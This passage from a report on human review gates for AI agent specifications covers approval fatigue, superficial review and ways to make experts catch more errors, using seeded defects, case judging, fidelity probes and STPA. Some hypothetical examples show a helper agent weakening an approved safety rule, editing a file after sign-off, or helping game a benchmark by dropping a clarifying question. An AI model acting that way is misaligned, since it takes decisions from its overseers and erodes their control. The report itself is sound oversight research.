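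Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts it. A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day, usually to do something harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, and they had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing human approval with an automated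 check.

Mitchell and colleagues connect approval fatigue with older research on automation. People with automation bias accept a machine's output instead of checking it independently. Routine approvals encourage quick judgements, and people find it hard to switch to slower, more deliberate thinking mid-task. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who leave their work to AI gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it. This seems less of a danger for an expert who still does science every day and occasionally reviews an agent specification.

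A gate differs from a permission request because it comes up only a few times in a project and involves a whole document. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. A rejection suggests that the user read at least some of the plan, though it doesn't show that they found an error. The risk of a superficial review at a gate grows if the helper agent splits its revisions into dozens of small diffs, each with its own accept button, because the expert is then in effect answering permission requests.

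### Fluent wording

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers of academic papers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. Language models made these signs unreliable by letting anyone produce good prose, so Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. This is an opinion paper about academic publishing, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users mistook ChatGPT's fluent style for a sign of accuracy.

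Normalising may make this worse in an agent specification. An expert who says "don't return too many results, maybe ten or so" sounds unsure. Once this is normalised to "Return at most ten results", it looks as firm as the rules the expert was certain about, and the reviewer can no longer tell from the wording which rules need another look. None of these studies tested whether polished specifications receive less scrutiny than rough ones, so this cause is plausible but has no direct support.

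### Content that one reviewer leaves to the other

CARE requires approval from both experts and developers, which could lead each to rely on the other. For example, the rule "list the latest version of each product" does not distinguish quick satellite data from corrected data. The expert may assume that the developer has checked the rule because "version" is a field in the catalogue, while the developer may assume that the expert has checked it because it concerns data quality. Both could then sign without having examined it.

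There is little evidence on how often this happens between people. The closest evidence comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where the second reviewer was usually a machine. As the share of code changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Developers may have relied on the automated reviewer, but they also had twice as much to review. Part of the decline also occurred because the company began to approve some changes automatically towards the end of the study.

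Sometimes a reviewer has to rely on somebody else. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the direction is as expected. Less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. One participant understood what the code should produce but didn't fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests.

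Approval requests can also omit information that a skilled reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users approved actions automatically, and in 31 they approved a command without being able to see what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

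CARE reduces this problem by keeping its artifacts in plain text. But an Earth scientist who signs off on a tool inventory may still be approving data formats and quotas they don't understand and so couldn't check.

### Passing tests and CARE's warning

A reviewer who can't judge the content can easily rely on tests instead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, lists difficulty reviewing agent-written code among their problems. One of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Some participants in the programming experiment did the same, even though the instructions had warned them about the limits of the checks.

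This shortcut can be more misleading for an agent specification, because the tests may come from the document under review. Ramachandran and colleagues also worry that a team may gradually fit its agent to the benchmark by adjusting the artifacts and the prompt, running the benchmark, and keeping whatever raises the score. The helper agent may contribute by steering its questions towards what the benchmark covers.

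People repeatedly look at the rules that affect the score. A rule that doesn't affect the score may get human attention only at the gate, so if that review is superficial, nobody examines the rule. Any failure the rule causes then goes untested while the score improves.

Suppose the dataset agent must ask for dates when a request has none. If the benchmark scores only the datasets the agent returns, and nobody answers its questions, asking earns no points. The team replaces the question with a default date range, and the score goes up. Users now get data for a period they never chose, and only a careful review of the new rule would have caught this problem.

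Ramachandran and colleagues present this as a risk and don't report that it happened at NASA. Still, it is a good reason to look closely when a team changes a safety constraint because of a benchmark result.

### Evidence that lighter review did no obvious harm

The company that He and colleagues studied seems to have suffered no harm from lighter human review. Developers' average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 proposed changes a month, while the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

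A reversion means that somebody noticed a problem and chose to undo the change. If lighter review had let through much more code that broke things quickly and visibly, reversions should have become more common. The flat reversion rate is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality and against the claim that superficial review always causes immediate damage.

The reversion rate doesn't establish that the code was equally good. A team may fix a defect with a new change instead of reversing the old one, and it won't reverse a change for a defect that nobody has found. Code that becomes harder to maintain may cause trouble only years later. The rate is also a share of all changes, so a large number of safe changes can hide an increase in bad ones. The number of reversions per developer did rise, though more slowly than output. Automated review had also expanded, so the company hadn't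 simply removed scrutiny.

A CARE team would learn even less from reversions. Faulty code often crashes or fails a test written for another purpose, but a weakened guardrail doesn't crash anything, and the target agent may follow it for months before a request exposes the mistake.

### Checking lightly on purpose

Careful reading of every line would be a poor use of experts' time. The interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* sensibly checked important work more closely than unimportant work. Reid and colleagues recommend that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review high-impact or irreversible ones.

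A quick look is enough for some rules in a specification, such as whether the agent lists a dataset's name or its dates first. A review becomes superficial when the reviewer signs off on a part without the careful examination it needs. It helps to record which parts received only a light check, because otherwise "approved" doesn't show whether the handling of embargoed data was examined more carefully than the order of two columns.

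It is hard to judge an artifact's stakes without reading it closely. CARE's output file mostly concerns formatting, but it also specifies what the agent does when data are incomplete and when it should withhold an answer. A reviewer who assumes this file is the least dangerous artifact and skims it may miss a safety constraint.

### Signs of a superficial review

Reid and colleagues suggest tracking several figures, including the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item and how often reviewers override the system. The studies of programmers suggest a few more. All of them can mislead:

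| Sign | What it may indicate | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Very short review time | Nobody read the whole artifact | An expert can check familiar material quickly, and an open file doesn't prove that anyone is reading it |
| Many approvals per hour, or an old queue | Reviewers have too much to do | These figures measure workload, and the items may be trivial |
| Few changes or rejections | Reviewers accept whatever they receive | The drafts may be good, and reviewers can polish a rule without noticing that it is wrong |
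| Approval without comment | Nobody examined the content | A careful reader may have found nothing to say, and comments are easy to add for show |
| Low confidence | The reviewer has doubts | High confidence is no reassurance, since most people who missed silent defects were confident |
| Long pauses in typing | The reviewer is reading or thinking | The reviewer may be doing something else |
| Missed seeded defects | Reviewers overlook errors of that type | The result covers only the types of error that the team planted |

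Reviewers' ratings of their thoroughness were more useful than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 16 participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Comparing different people's ratings didn't show who had checked more. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs either.

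Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on defects they resolved, compared with 43% on defects they missed. Pause time would be a poor target for a team, because reviewers can stop typing without reviewing more carefully.

It is better to ask reviewers which case they tried the rule on. Someone who answers "a request that matches only embargoed data" has tried a case that could have revealed the error. Judging the answers is difficult, though. When two of the researchers independently classified a sample of the programmers' messages and tests, they agreed only 75% of the time, even though they already knew what the defects were.

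## Ways to make a gate catch more

Asking reviewers which case they tried on a rule can expose a superficial review, but only after the review is over. A team can also change the review itself by giving reviewers different tasks or having software do some of the checking. Nobody has tested any of these measures at a CARE gate. The available figures come from code review, programming exercises, requirements inspection and web-browsing agents. A team can use them to decide what to try, but not to predict how many more errors a gate would catch.

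### The expert writes first

The easiest measure is for the expert to list the most important facts and prohibitions before opening the draft. The team then compares the list with the draft. A prohibition that appears only on the list is an omission that reviewers might have missed even with careful reading. The comparison also makes it easy to see a changed obligation, such as "never" on the list and "where possible" in the draft.

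The best evidence for this order comes from a code review experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, and 29 experienced developers wrote 72 reviews. The developers started a third of the reviews from nothing, a third from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and a third from a supposedly automatic review that named every planted issue. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite the experiment as a reason not to trust AI-written reviews too much, because the reviews redirected experts' attention without helping them find more serious bugs.

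Developers reported a median of 50% of the planted issues, with or without ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT had already found 42% on average, so the developers who started from its reviews added very little. Between them they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those who started without a review. The reviews that built on ChatGPT's contained more issues, 11.8 on average against 7.7, but the additional ones tended to be minor. ChatGPT missed some serious bugs, including one that converted numbers to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16. Nobody saved a significant amount of time, and even the developers who received a perfect review had to check each comment against the code.

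Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automatic review only after they have submitted their own comments. They didn't test that order, and current models would find more than GPT-4 did. But the automatic review redirected reviewers' attention, and the same could easily happen at a gate, because a helper agent's draft also steers where the reader looks.

An expert might need 15 minutes to write the list. It will have gaps, just as physicians' own discharge notes left out many of the details that the AI drafts omitted. A second expert who didn't take part in the interview should also write one, since the first is likely to forget the same things they forgot in the interview.

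### Reading with an assigned role

*The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) describes three reading methods for reviewers. In ad hoc reading, reviewers follow their own interests and experience. In the second method, they work through a checklist. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the viewpoint of a different person who depends on the document, such as a tester or a user.

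Basili, Green and colleagues (1996), in *The empirical investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested it on software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The method requires each reader to make something from the document. The tester writes test cases, the developer sketches a design, and the reader who represents users writes a manual. While writing a test for each requirement, the tester also answers five questions, which in shortened form are:

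- Is there enough information to write the test and say what counts as passing?
- Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
- Will the test give the correct value in the correct units?
- Could a developer interpret the requirement differently, and would that affect the test?
- Does the requirement make sense, given what is known about the application?

These questions would work well on the search agent's draft rules. The rule "Avoid returning embargoed data where possible" should fail the first question, and "list the latest version of each product" should fail the one about other interpretations.

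In the experiment, the developers first looked for seeded defects with their usual method. They then trained in perspective-based reading and searched different documents. Two documents, about a cash machine and a parking garage, had 16 or 17 pages and 27 to 29 defects each. Two about spaceflight software had 27 pages and 15 defects each. Everyone read alone, and the researchers combined the findings of one tester, one designer and one user to simulate a team. These teams found significantly more of the defects than simulated teams using the usual method.

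Everyone used the new method second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who had just learned the new method might have kept using it when asked to go back to the old one.

Later results are mixed. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several experiments that favoured perspectives over checklists, including one with 50 students. But *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) cites an experiment on design diagrams in which checklist readers found 70% of defects and perspective readers 69%. Its own experiment found no significant difference between checklists and ad hoc reading, so a general checklist may add little. Questions written for a particular kind of document look more promising, since the security-specific method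 caught most planted omissions.

Basili and colleagues put the cost at over $1,000 per participant for two days, in 1990s prices, including training time. A gate review would cost much less. The main expense is writing the tests, which a CARE team needs in phase 5 anyway.

### Judging cases instead of rules

People are often better at saying what should happen in a particular case than at judging a general rule. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a programming tool built on this idea. A user describes a function in ordinary language, and a language model writes several candidate programs and some tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It shows the user a test that some candidates pass and others fail, and asks whether the test's expected result is right. It discards the candidates that don't match the user's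 answer, and can then repeat the process.

In Lahiri's example, a user requests the elements that two lists share. TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A "no" shows that the user wants each shared element only once, which the request didn't specify.

TiCoder chooses the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

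s = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

A score of 1 means either answer eliminates half the candidates. A score of 0 means all the candidates behave the same, so asking the question would waste the user's time.

A helper agent could use the same score to choose cases for a gate. Suppose it lists four possible readings of "avoid returning embargoed data where possible":

- never return the data
- return them only to users with the owner's permission
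- return them with a warning if nothing else matches
- return them without a warning if nothing else matches

| Case | Readings that return the data | Readings that withhold them | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A released and an embargoed dataset match, and the user has no permission | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Only an embargoed dataset matches, and the user has permission | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Only an embargoed dataset matches, and the user has no permission | 2 | 2 | 1 |

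The obvious case, with a released alternative, reveals nothing, so the helper agent should start with the last one.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 programmers. In each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five candidates. They worked in a different way for each task:

| What participants did | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
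|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Examined the programs directly | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First judged two proposed test results | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First supplied the two test results themselves | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the one from 40% to 64% wasn't, and neither were the differences in time. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced mental load. Some of the benefit came from correct answers eliminating one or two faulty programs before participants chose. That can't explain all of it, since choosing at random among three programs instead of five only raises the chance of success from 20% to 33%.

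People who are shown a proposed answer may accept it even when it is wrong. In one question, participants had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. If TiCoder had proposed 3, some participants would probably have accepted it.

At a gate, two experts should separately answer cases about safety constraints before they see what the draft implies. They also need an "unsure" option, because a wrong answer could remove the correct reading of a rule, just as a wrong answer in TiCoder eliminates the correct program. An "unsure" answer may also reveal a decision that nobody has made.

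### Planting errors to measure attention

Seeded defects show whether a review could have found errors of that kind, though they don't improve a draft directly. Someone who isn't reviewing the draft plants a few defects in a copy and keeps a list of them.

The number that reviewers find also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the team plants s errors, and the reviewers find k of them along with r real errors. If planted and real errors are equally hard to find, the estimated number of real errors is

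N = r × s / k

If a reviewer finds four of eight planted errors and ten real ones, the estimated total of real errors, N, is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, so about ten remain. Unlike capture-recapture, this method works with a single reviewer, but it is just as rough. Finding four out of eight is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, which would put the total between 12 and 64. A team would need to combine results from several gates before relying on the number.

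The planted errors also have to be realistic. Tufano and colleagues avoided bugs that would crash a program, because reviewers would notice them too easily. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model break one requirement at a time while leaving the others intact, and discarded any faulty version that the existing tests caught. For an agent specification, a team could weaken a rule that says "never", swap two similar terms or delete a rule. Deletions are worth including because omissions are among the hardest errors to notice.

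Planted errors take time to write, and one left in the file by mistake would enter the target agent's prompt. A team should plant them in a separate copy and compare the final version with the clean draft before approval. It should also tell reviewers that drafts may contain planted errors, but not how many, so that they don't stop looking once they have found them all. The team should then show reviewers their results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers caught more silent defects after learning how they had done so far.

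### Short drafts that show changes and sources

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes with known bugs. The reviewers were less likely to detect bugs in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Yang and colleagues had expected this because earlier research found that people also review such changes less well. A CARE team could therefore review the guardrails and the output format separately, even if both are ready on the same day.

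When a draft returns after corrections, showing only the changed lines saves reading time but can hide a conflict with a rule elsewhere. In the same study, the odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times higher when it was visible in the changed lines than when finding it required other information. A reviewer should see the changed rule together with any others that use the same terms. This takes little effort if the team has already standardised its vocabulary.

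Each statement should also link to the part of the interview it came from, or be labeled as the helper agent's proposal. An expert could then compare "return at most ten results" in the specification with "maybe ten or so" in the interview in seconds. But a link only helps if somebody follows it, and some evidence suggests that the mere presence of supporting material makes people less suspicious.

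### Three studies of how to display an agent's work

That evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Its three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 participants, tested how the display of an agent's work affects people's ability to find its errors. The agent used a web browser to answer questions and carry out tasks, so its users checked results rather than rules.

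The initial study used the existing display of Magentic-UI, a research system that shows the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Participants found the display long and repetitive. The tasks were ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. In the aquarium task, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent often couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only half of the participants in those cases noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

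The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to the evidence, and what they called a specification. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
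|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Others cited evidence that didn't support the answer. Each display was tested with different questions, so easier questions may account for some of the differences between displays.

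In the final study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record of the agent's actions. Twelve new participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident in it, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the old display.

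The green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly considered complete still received one. A helper agent's draft should list its assumptions and unanswered topics, which participants found useful, but reviewers rather than the helper agent should tick any boxes in the artifact.

### Consistency checks and fidelity probes

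Ordinary software can do some checks without a language model. It can confirm that every tool named in the reasoning policy appears in the tool inventory, or flag two files that give different limits for the same setting. These checks take very little time or computation to repeat after every edit.

Contradictions in prose are harder to catch. *Two Truths and A Lie?* cites research in which GPT-4 looked for ambiguities, conflicts and inconsistencies in sets of requirements. Between 41% and 61% of its warnings were correct, depending on the case. Someone would have to read all the false alarms, so such a tool is most useful on a short file.

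Lahiri describes two further tests for specifications that software can evaluate. A specification is sound if it accepts results known to be right, and complete if it rejects results that someone has deliberately altered. Automatic versions of these checks found five mistakes that human labelling had missed. A team can also apply both tests by hand. For example, the rule "return only released datasets that match the request" is sound but incomplete, because it still accepts an answer after someone removes some of the matching datasets.

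Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, check specifications of old business software that a company wants to replace. A language model reads the existing program and writes questions with reference answers, such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000. A model then answers each question from the specification alone. The specification has a contradiction if it gives 20% where the program gives 15%, and a gap if it has no answer. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the program and the specification agree.

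Seven rounds of automatic revision raised fidelity from 59% to 89% on 15 programs from a credit card application, measured with 911 questions that the revising model never saw. A model that worked without the questions, comparing the program with the specification and revising freely, reached 82%.

The automatic edits also did damage. An expert checked 30 of them and found that five had introduced incorrect claims. Erata and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why progress eventually stops. If F is the current fidelity, π the share of failing questions that a revision repairs, and r the share of correct ones that it breaks, then the new fidelity is

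F′ = (1 − r)F + π(1 − F)

For 13 of the 15 programs, the first revision repaired 63.4% of the failures and broke 5.2% of the correct answers, which raised fidelity from 59.0% to 81.9%. As fidelity rises, fewer failures remain to repair and there are more correct answers to break. In the last revision of all 15 programs, 21 answers improved and 21 got worse. A person should therefore approve each automatic correction separately, and the team should stop automatic revision once it breaks as many answers as it repairs.

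A new agent has no existing program to supply the reference answers. The expert's answers could serve as the reference if the expert wrote them before seeing the draft, though nobody has tested this. The comparison would also have to be stricter than the one Erata and colleagues used, which let an exact limit agree with a general statement that a limit exists. A comparison that lenient might count "avoid where possible" as agreeing with "never".

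The evaluation used 435 million tokens (word fragments) of model input, not counting the revisions. Twenty questions about a two-page artifact would use far fewer. People would need to write good reference answers and check the disagreements. Some of those disagreements would be false leads, since the model's verdicts were wrong for 27 of 120 questions about the original specifications.

### What happens when agents write the tests

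A coding agent can turn a written rule into a test harness, a program that tries many situations and reports any violations. This could help before approval as well as after, because if two agents write conflicting tests for the same rule, the rule is probably ambiguous.

Zhong and colleagues tested how well agents do this on 291 requirements from 13 open-source software projects. A good harness had to reject a program that violated the requirement and accept every program that satisfied it, including ones written differently from the example the agent had seen.

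| Agent | Violations detected | False alarms | Fully correct harnesses | Cost per requirement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 82% | 23% | 62% | $0.74 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 21% | 50% | $1.79 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 27% | 45% | $0.43 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74% | 15% | 63% | $1.48 |

The false alarms mostly came from tests that checked for things not in the requirement. The agents tended to copy details from the example program, despite instructions to follow the written requirement. When Zhong and colleagues gave them a faulty example program without telling them it was faulty, the share of fully correct harnesses fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, it fell from 52% to 21% on the same 100 requirements.

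The violations were deliberately hard to catch, since the projects' own tests had missed them. Still, a CARE team with a prototype should be careful about showing it to the agent that writes the tests. If the prototype defaults to the last 30 days when a request has no dates, the tests may treat that default as correct. The test-writing agent should work from the written rules and the expert's answers to concrete cases.

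### AI reviewers

The benchmark in *Two Truths and A Lie?* (September 2026) tested whether language models can review requirements by themselves, using 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had agreed which requirements broke which of nine quality criteria. Ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI then reviewed the requirements 100 times each.

The models missed problems much more often than they raised false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of the problems and wrongly flagged 11% of the places that had none. GPT-5 found 47% but wrongly flagged 24%. Newer models weren't always better, and GPT-5.5 found only 30%. So a clean report from such a reviewer is weak evidence that a draft is sound.

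Claude Opus 4.7 found half of the ambiguous requirements in a typical run, but it never identified an unnecessary one and missed about nine in ten of those that misrepresented their source. An expert's attention is therefore most valuable for checking whether a rule belongs in the specification and whether it is true.

AI reviewers do better on code. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of known bugs, counting only its five most important comments. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Five months earlier, the best figure was 47.7%. The top models did noticeably worse on a company's private code, partly because finding its bugs more often required knowledge that wasn't in the changed lines. Agent specifications probably pose the same problem, since much of the relevant knowledge is in the expert's head.

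Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They combined the bugs that people had found in the past with those that the AI found separately. They assumed that people would find the same bugs after seeing the AI's comments, which the experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt. A team is more likely to get the full benefit if people finish their own reviews before seeing the AI's comments.

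### When the checker shares the drafter's errors

Asking the model that wrote a draft to check it can catch accidental slips, because the model may not make the same slip twice. It is much less likely to catch a stable misunderstanding. Suppose the model interprets "latest version" as the dataset with the newest observations and writes a rule on that basis. When it later checks the rule, it interprets the phrase the same way and misses the error. The errors left in a draft are largely ones the model didn't detect while writing, so a checker built on the same model has a poor chance of finding them.

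A new conversation or a different prompt doesn't remove the misunderstanding, but using a model from another company may remove it. Researchers often take this precaution. Yang and colleagues used judges from three model families to reduce the risk that a judge would favour its own family. Zhong and colleagues had a Claude model write faulty programs and a GPT model confirm the faults.

None of these studies measured how many errors a drafter and checker share, but work by Erata and colleagues suggests they may share some. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, revised the specifications and judged the results. It found that three revisions improved fidelity by 31.6 percentage points, while two models from other families judged the same documents and put the improvement at 25.5 and 27.3 points. Shared errors could explain the difference, but the other two judges may also just have been stricter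 or less accurate.

Different models learn from much of the same text, so a checker can share the drafter's misunderstanding even if another company made it. What the checker reads matters at least as much as which company made it. Besides the draft, it should have the interview transcript and the list the expert wrote first, because neither depends on the drafter's interpretation.

### A procedure for one gate

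These measures fit into a single review. In this invented example, three people review the dataset agent's guardrail file, which has 14 rules on two pages: the scientist whom the helper agent interviewed, a second scientist who wasn't at the interview, and the developer. A colleague from another project moderates, as in Fagan's inspections. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the times are estimates.

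1. **Write first (15 minutes).** Before seeing the draft, each scientist writes down the most important facts and prohibitions and answers a few questions about difficult cases. Both write "never return embargoed data". The second also writes "never list a withdrawn dataset".
2. **Prepare the draft.** The moderator checks that every rule links to the interview or carries a label as the helper agent's proposal, and that the file lists all unanswered topics. In a separate copy, the moderator changes a number, weakens a "must" and deletes a rule.
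3. **Read alone (40 minutes).** The interviewed scientist checks whether each rule is true. The second scientist imagines a user who wants something the agent must refuse. The developer writes a test for each rule, and gets stuck on "avoid returning embargoed data where possible". All three record their findings and the cases they tried.
4. **Judge cases (15 minutes).** The moderator presents cases on which plausible readings of a rule differ. The scientists answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" separately, then compare answers. Both would withhold an embargoed dataset even if nothing else matched, so the rule goes back to "never".
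5. **Read the software's findings (10 minutes).** A model from a different family than the helper agent has compared the clean draft with the transcript and the scientists' lists. It reports that no rule covers withdrawn datasets. The scientists decide whether to add one.
6. **Count the planted errors.** The reviewers found the changed number and the weakened "must" but missed the deleted rule. Since it was a safety constraint, they go through the topic list again to look for other missing rules.
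7. **Correct the clean draft.** The helper agent changes only the rules that need it. The reviewers compare the new wording with the expert's original words and reread any related rules. The moderator confirms that no planted error remains.
8. **Approve or return.** All three reviewers sign, and the record shows which rules they examined closely and which they only skimmed. If a scientist is still unsure about a safety constraint, the file doesn't pass.

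## Who may write, change and approve domain facts and safety constraints

Ramachandran and colleagues want domain truth and safety constraints to stay human-owned, but joint approval only partly ensures this. The three signatures on the guardrail file show who will answer for it if the dataset agent causes harm. They don't show who decided the rules or stop anyone from changing them the next day.

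### Deciding, changing and answering

Owning a safety constraint means deciding its content, controlling later changes to it, and answering for the result. A person can do any one of these without the others.

If a helper agent changes "never return embargoed data" to "avoid returning embargoed data where possible" and a scientist signs it without noticing, the agent has in effect decided the content, though the scientist is still accountable for it.

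An approved rule can still change after a careful review. Suppose the reviewers restore "never" and sign, but the helper agent then tidies the file before generating the prompt, which could weaken the rule again. Version history would show the edit to anyone who looked, but wouldn't keep it out of the prompt. To keep it out, a team can store a hash of the approved file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any edit changes the hash, so the software that builds the prompt can refuse a file that doesn't match. This works only if the helper agent can't also replace the stored hash.

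Whoever signs the file is formally responsible for it, but this can be unfair. A junior developer who signs because a senior scientist already has becomes responsible for the scientist's decision.

### Can people own a constraint that a model proposed?

Suppose the helper agent proposes the rule "never give the exact coordinates of rare plants", which no expert mentioned. An ecologist reads it, agrees and signs.

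One answer is that the rule is now human-owned regardless of its origin, just as a minister can own a law that civil servants drafted. If the ecologist can explain what harm the rule prevents and was free to change or reject it, the decision was the ecologist's. CARE lets helper agents propose revisions, so it depends on this view. Rejecting a good rule because a model proposed it first would also make the target agent less safe.

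The opposite answer is that choosing from a list is much less than writing one. Whoever writes the list directs the reader's attention, as ChatGPT's comments did in the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Long lists make this worse. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for possible harms from an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The researchers found 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, merged the hazards into 50, and designed safeguards for three. They were illustrating a method, so stopping at three was reasonable, and the list included dangers they hadn't anticipated, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. But nobody could credibly claim to have made a separate decision about each of the 1,159 hazards.

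The first answer seems right for a single rule and the second for the whole set. An expert can own a proposed rule if they can defend it without rereading the draft. But accepting 50 proposed rules one at a time doesn't mean the expert has judged that those 50 are enough. To judge that, someone has to think about which rules are needed before seeing the list.

### From a loss to a constraint

An expert can defend a rule more easily if the specification records the reason for that rule. Safety engineers have a method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT. It assumes that components can cause accidents by interacting unsafely, even when each one works as designed. The method suits AI agents because they can call a working tool at the wrong moment.

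Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, quote the main definitions from the method's handbook. In simpler words:

- A **loss** is damage to something that people with a stake in the system value.
- A **hazard** is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions.
- An **unsafe control action** is something a controller does, or fails to do, that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. The controller can be software or a person.
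- A **constraint** is a condition that the system must satisfy to prevent the hazard.

Here is an invented chain for the dataset agent. The loss is that a research team misses the chance to publish its own measurements first. The hazard is that outsiders can get the data before the embargo ends. The controller is the agent, and its control action is to return a dataset. STPA then considers four ways in which that action could be unsafe:

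| How the action could be unsafe | What the agent might do | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Return nothing, which exposes no embargoed data | None for this hazard |
| Provided | Return an embargoed dataset | Never return embargoed data |
| Wrong time or order | Return a dataset before checking its embargo | Check the embargo on every request, before returning anything |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Keep showing a saved result after the owners extend the embargo | Recheck saved results before showing them again |

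The scientist asked only for the second row. The two rows below it are new, and a developer can test both. The chain also shows why "where possible" is wrong. Outsiders get the data early whether or not another dataset matches the request, so the lack of an alternative doesn't justify an exception.

Everything in the table depends on somebody naming the loss first. If nobody thinks of the research team's interests, later systematic work, however thorough, won't produce an embargo rule. Deciding which losses matter is also a value judgement, which is a good reason to leave it to people.

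Researchers differ in whether they have a language model or an engineer draft the losses and hazards. Hong and colleagues let the model suggest affected people, losses and hazards from the start, and people judge which are relevant and important. Raeisdanaei and colleagues have engineers write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model proposes only unsafe actions and the scenarios that could cause them, and an engineer then dismisses the wrong ones and adds others.

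The second arrangement fits human ownership better because people make the value judgements before the model contributes. They still have a lot to read, though. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. They also cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or less of the models' STPA output was correct. Those models are old now, but an engineer reviewing 400 items would need much more accurate output.

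### A tool with compulsory slots and a blocked export

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool called Constitutional Meta-STPA that tries to make a model's analysis complete by design. The model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a written reason why there is none, so it can't silently skip a case. It must also write a constraint for every unsafe action.

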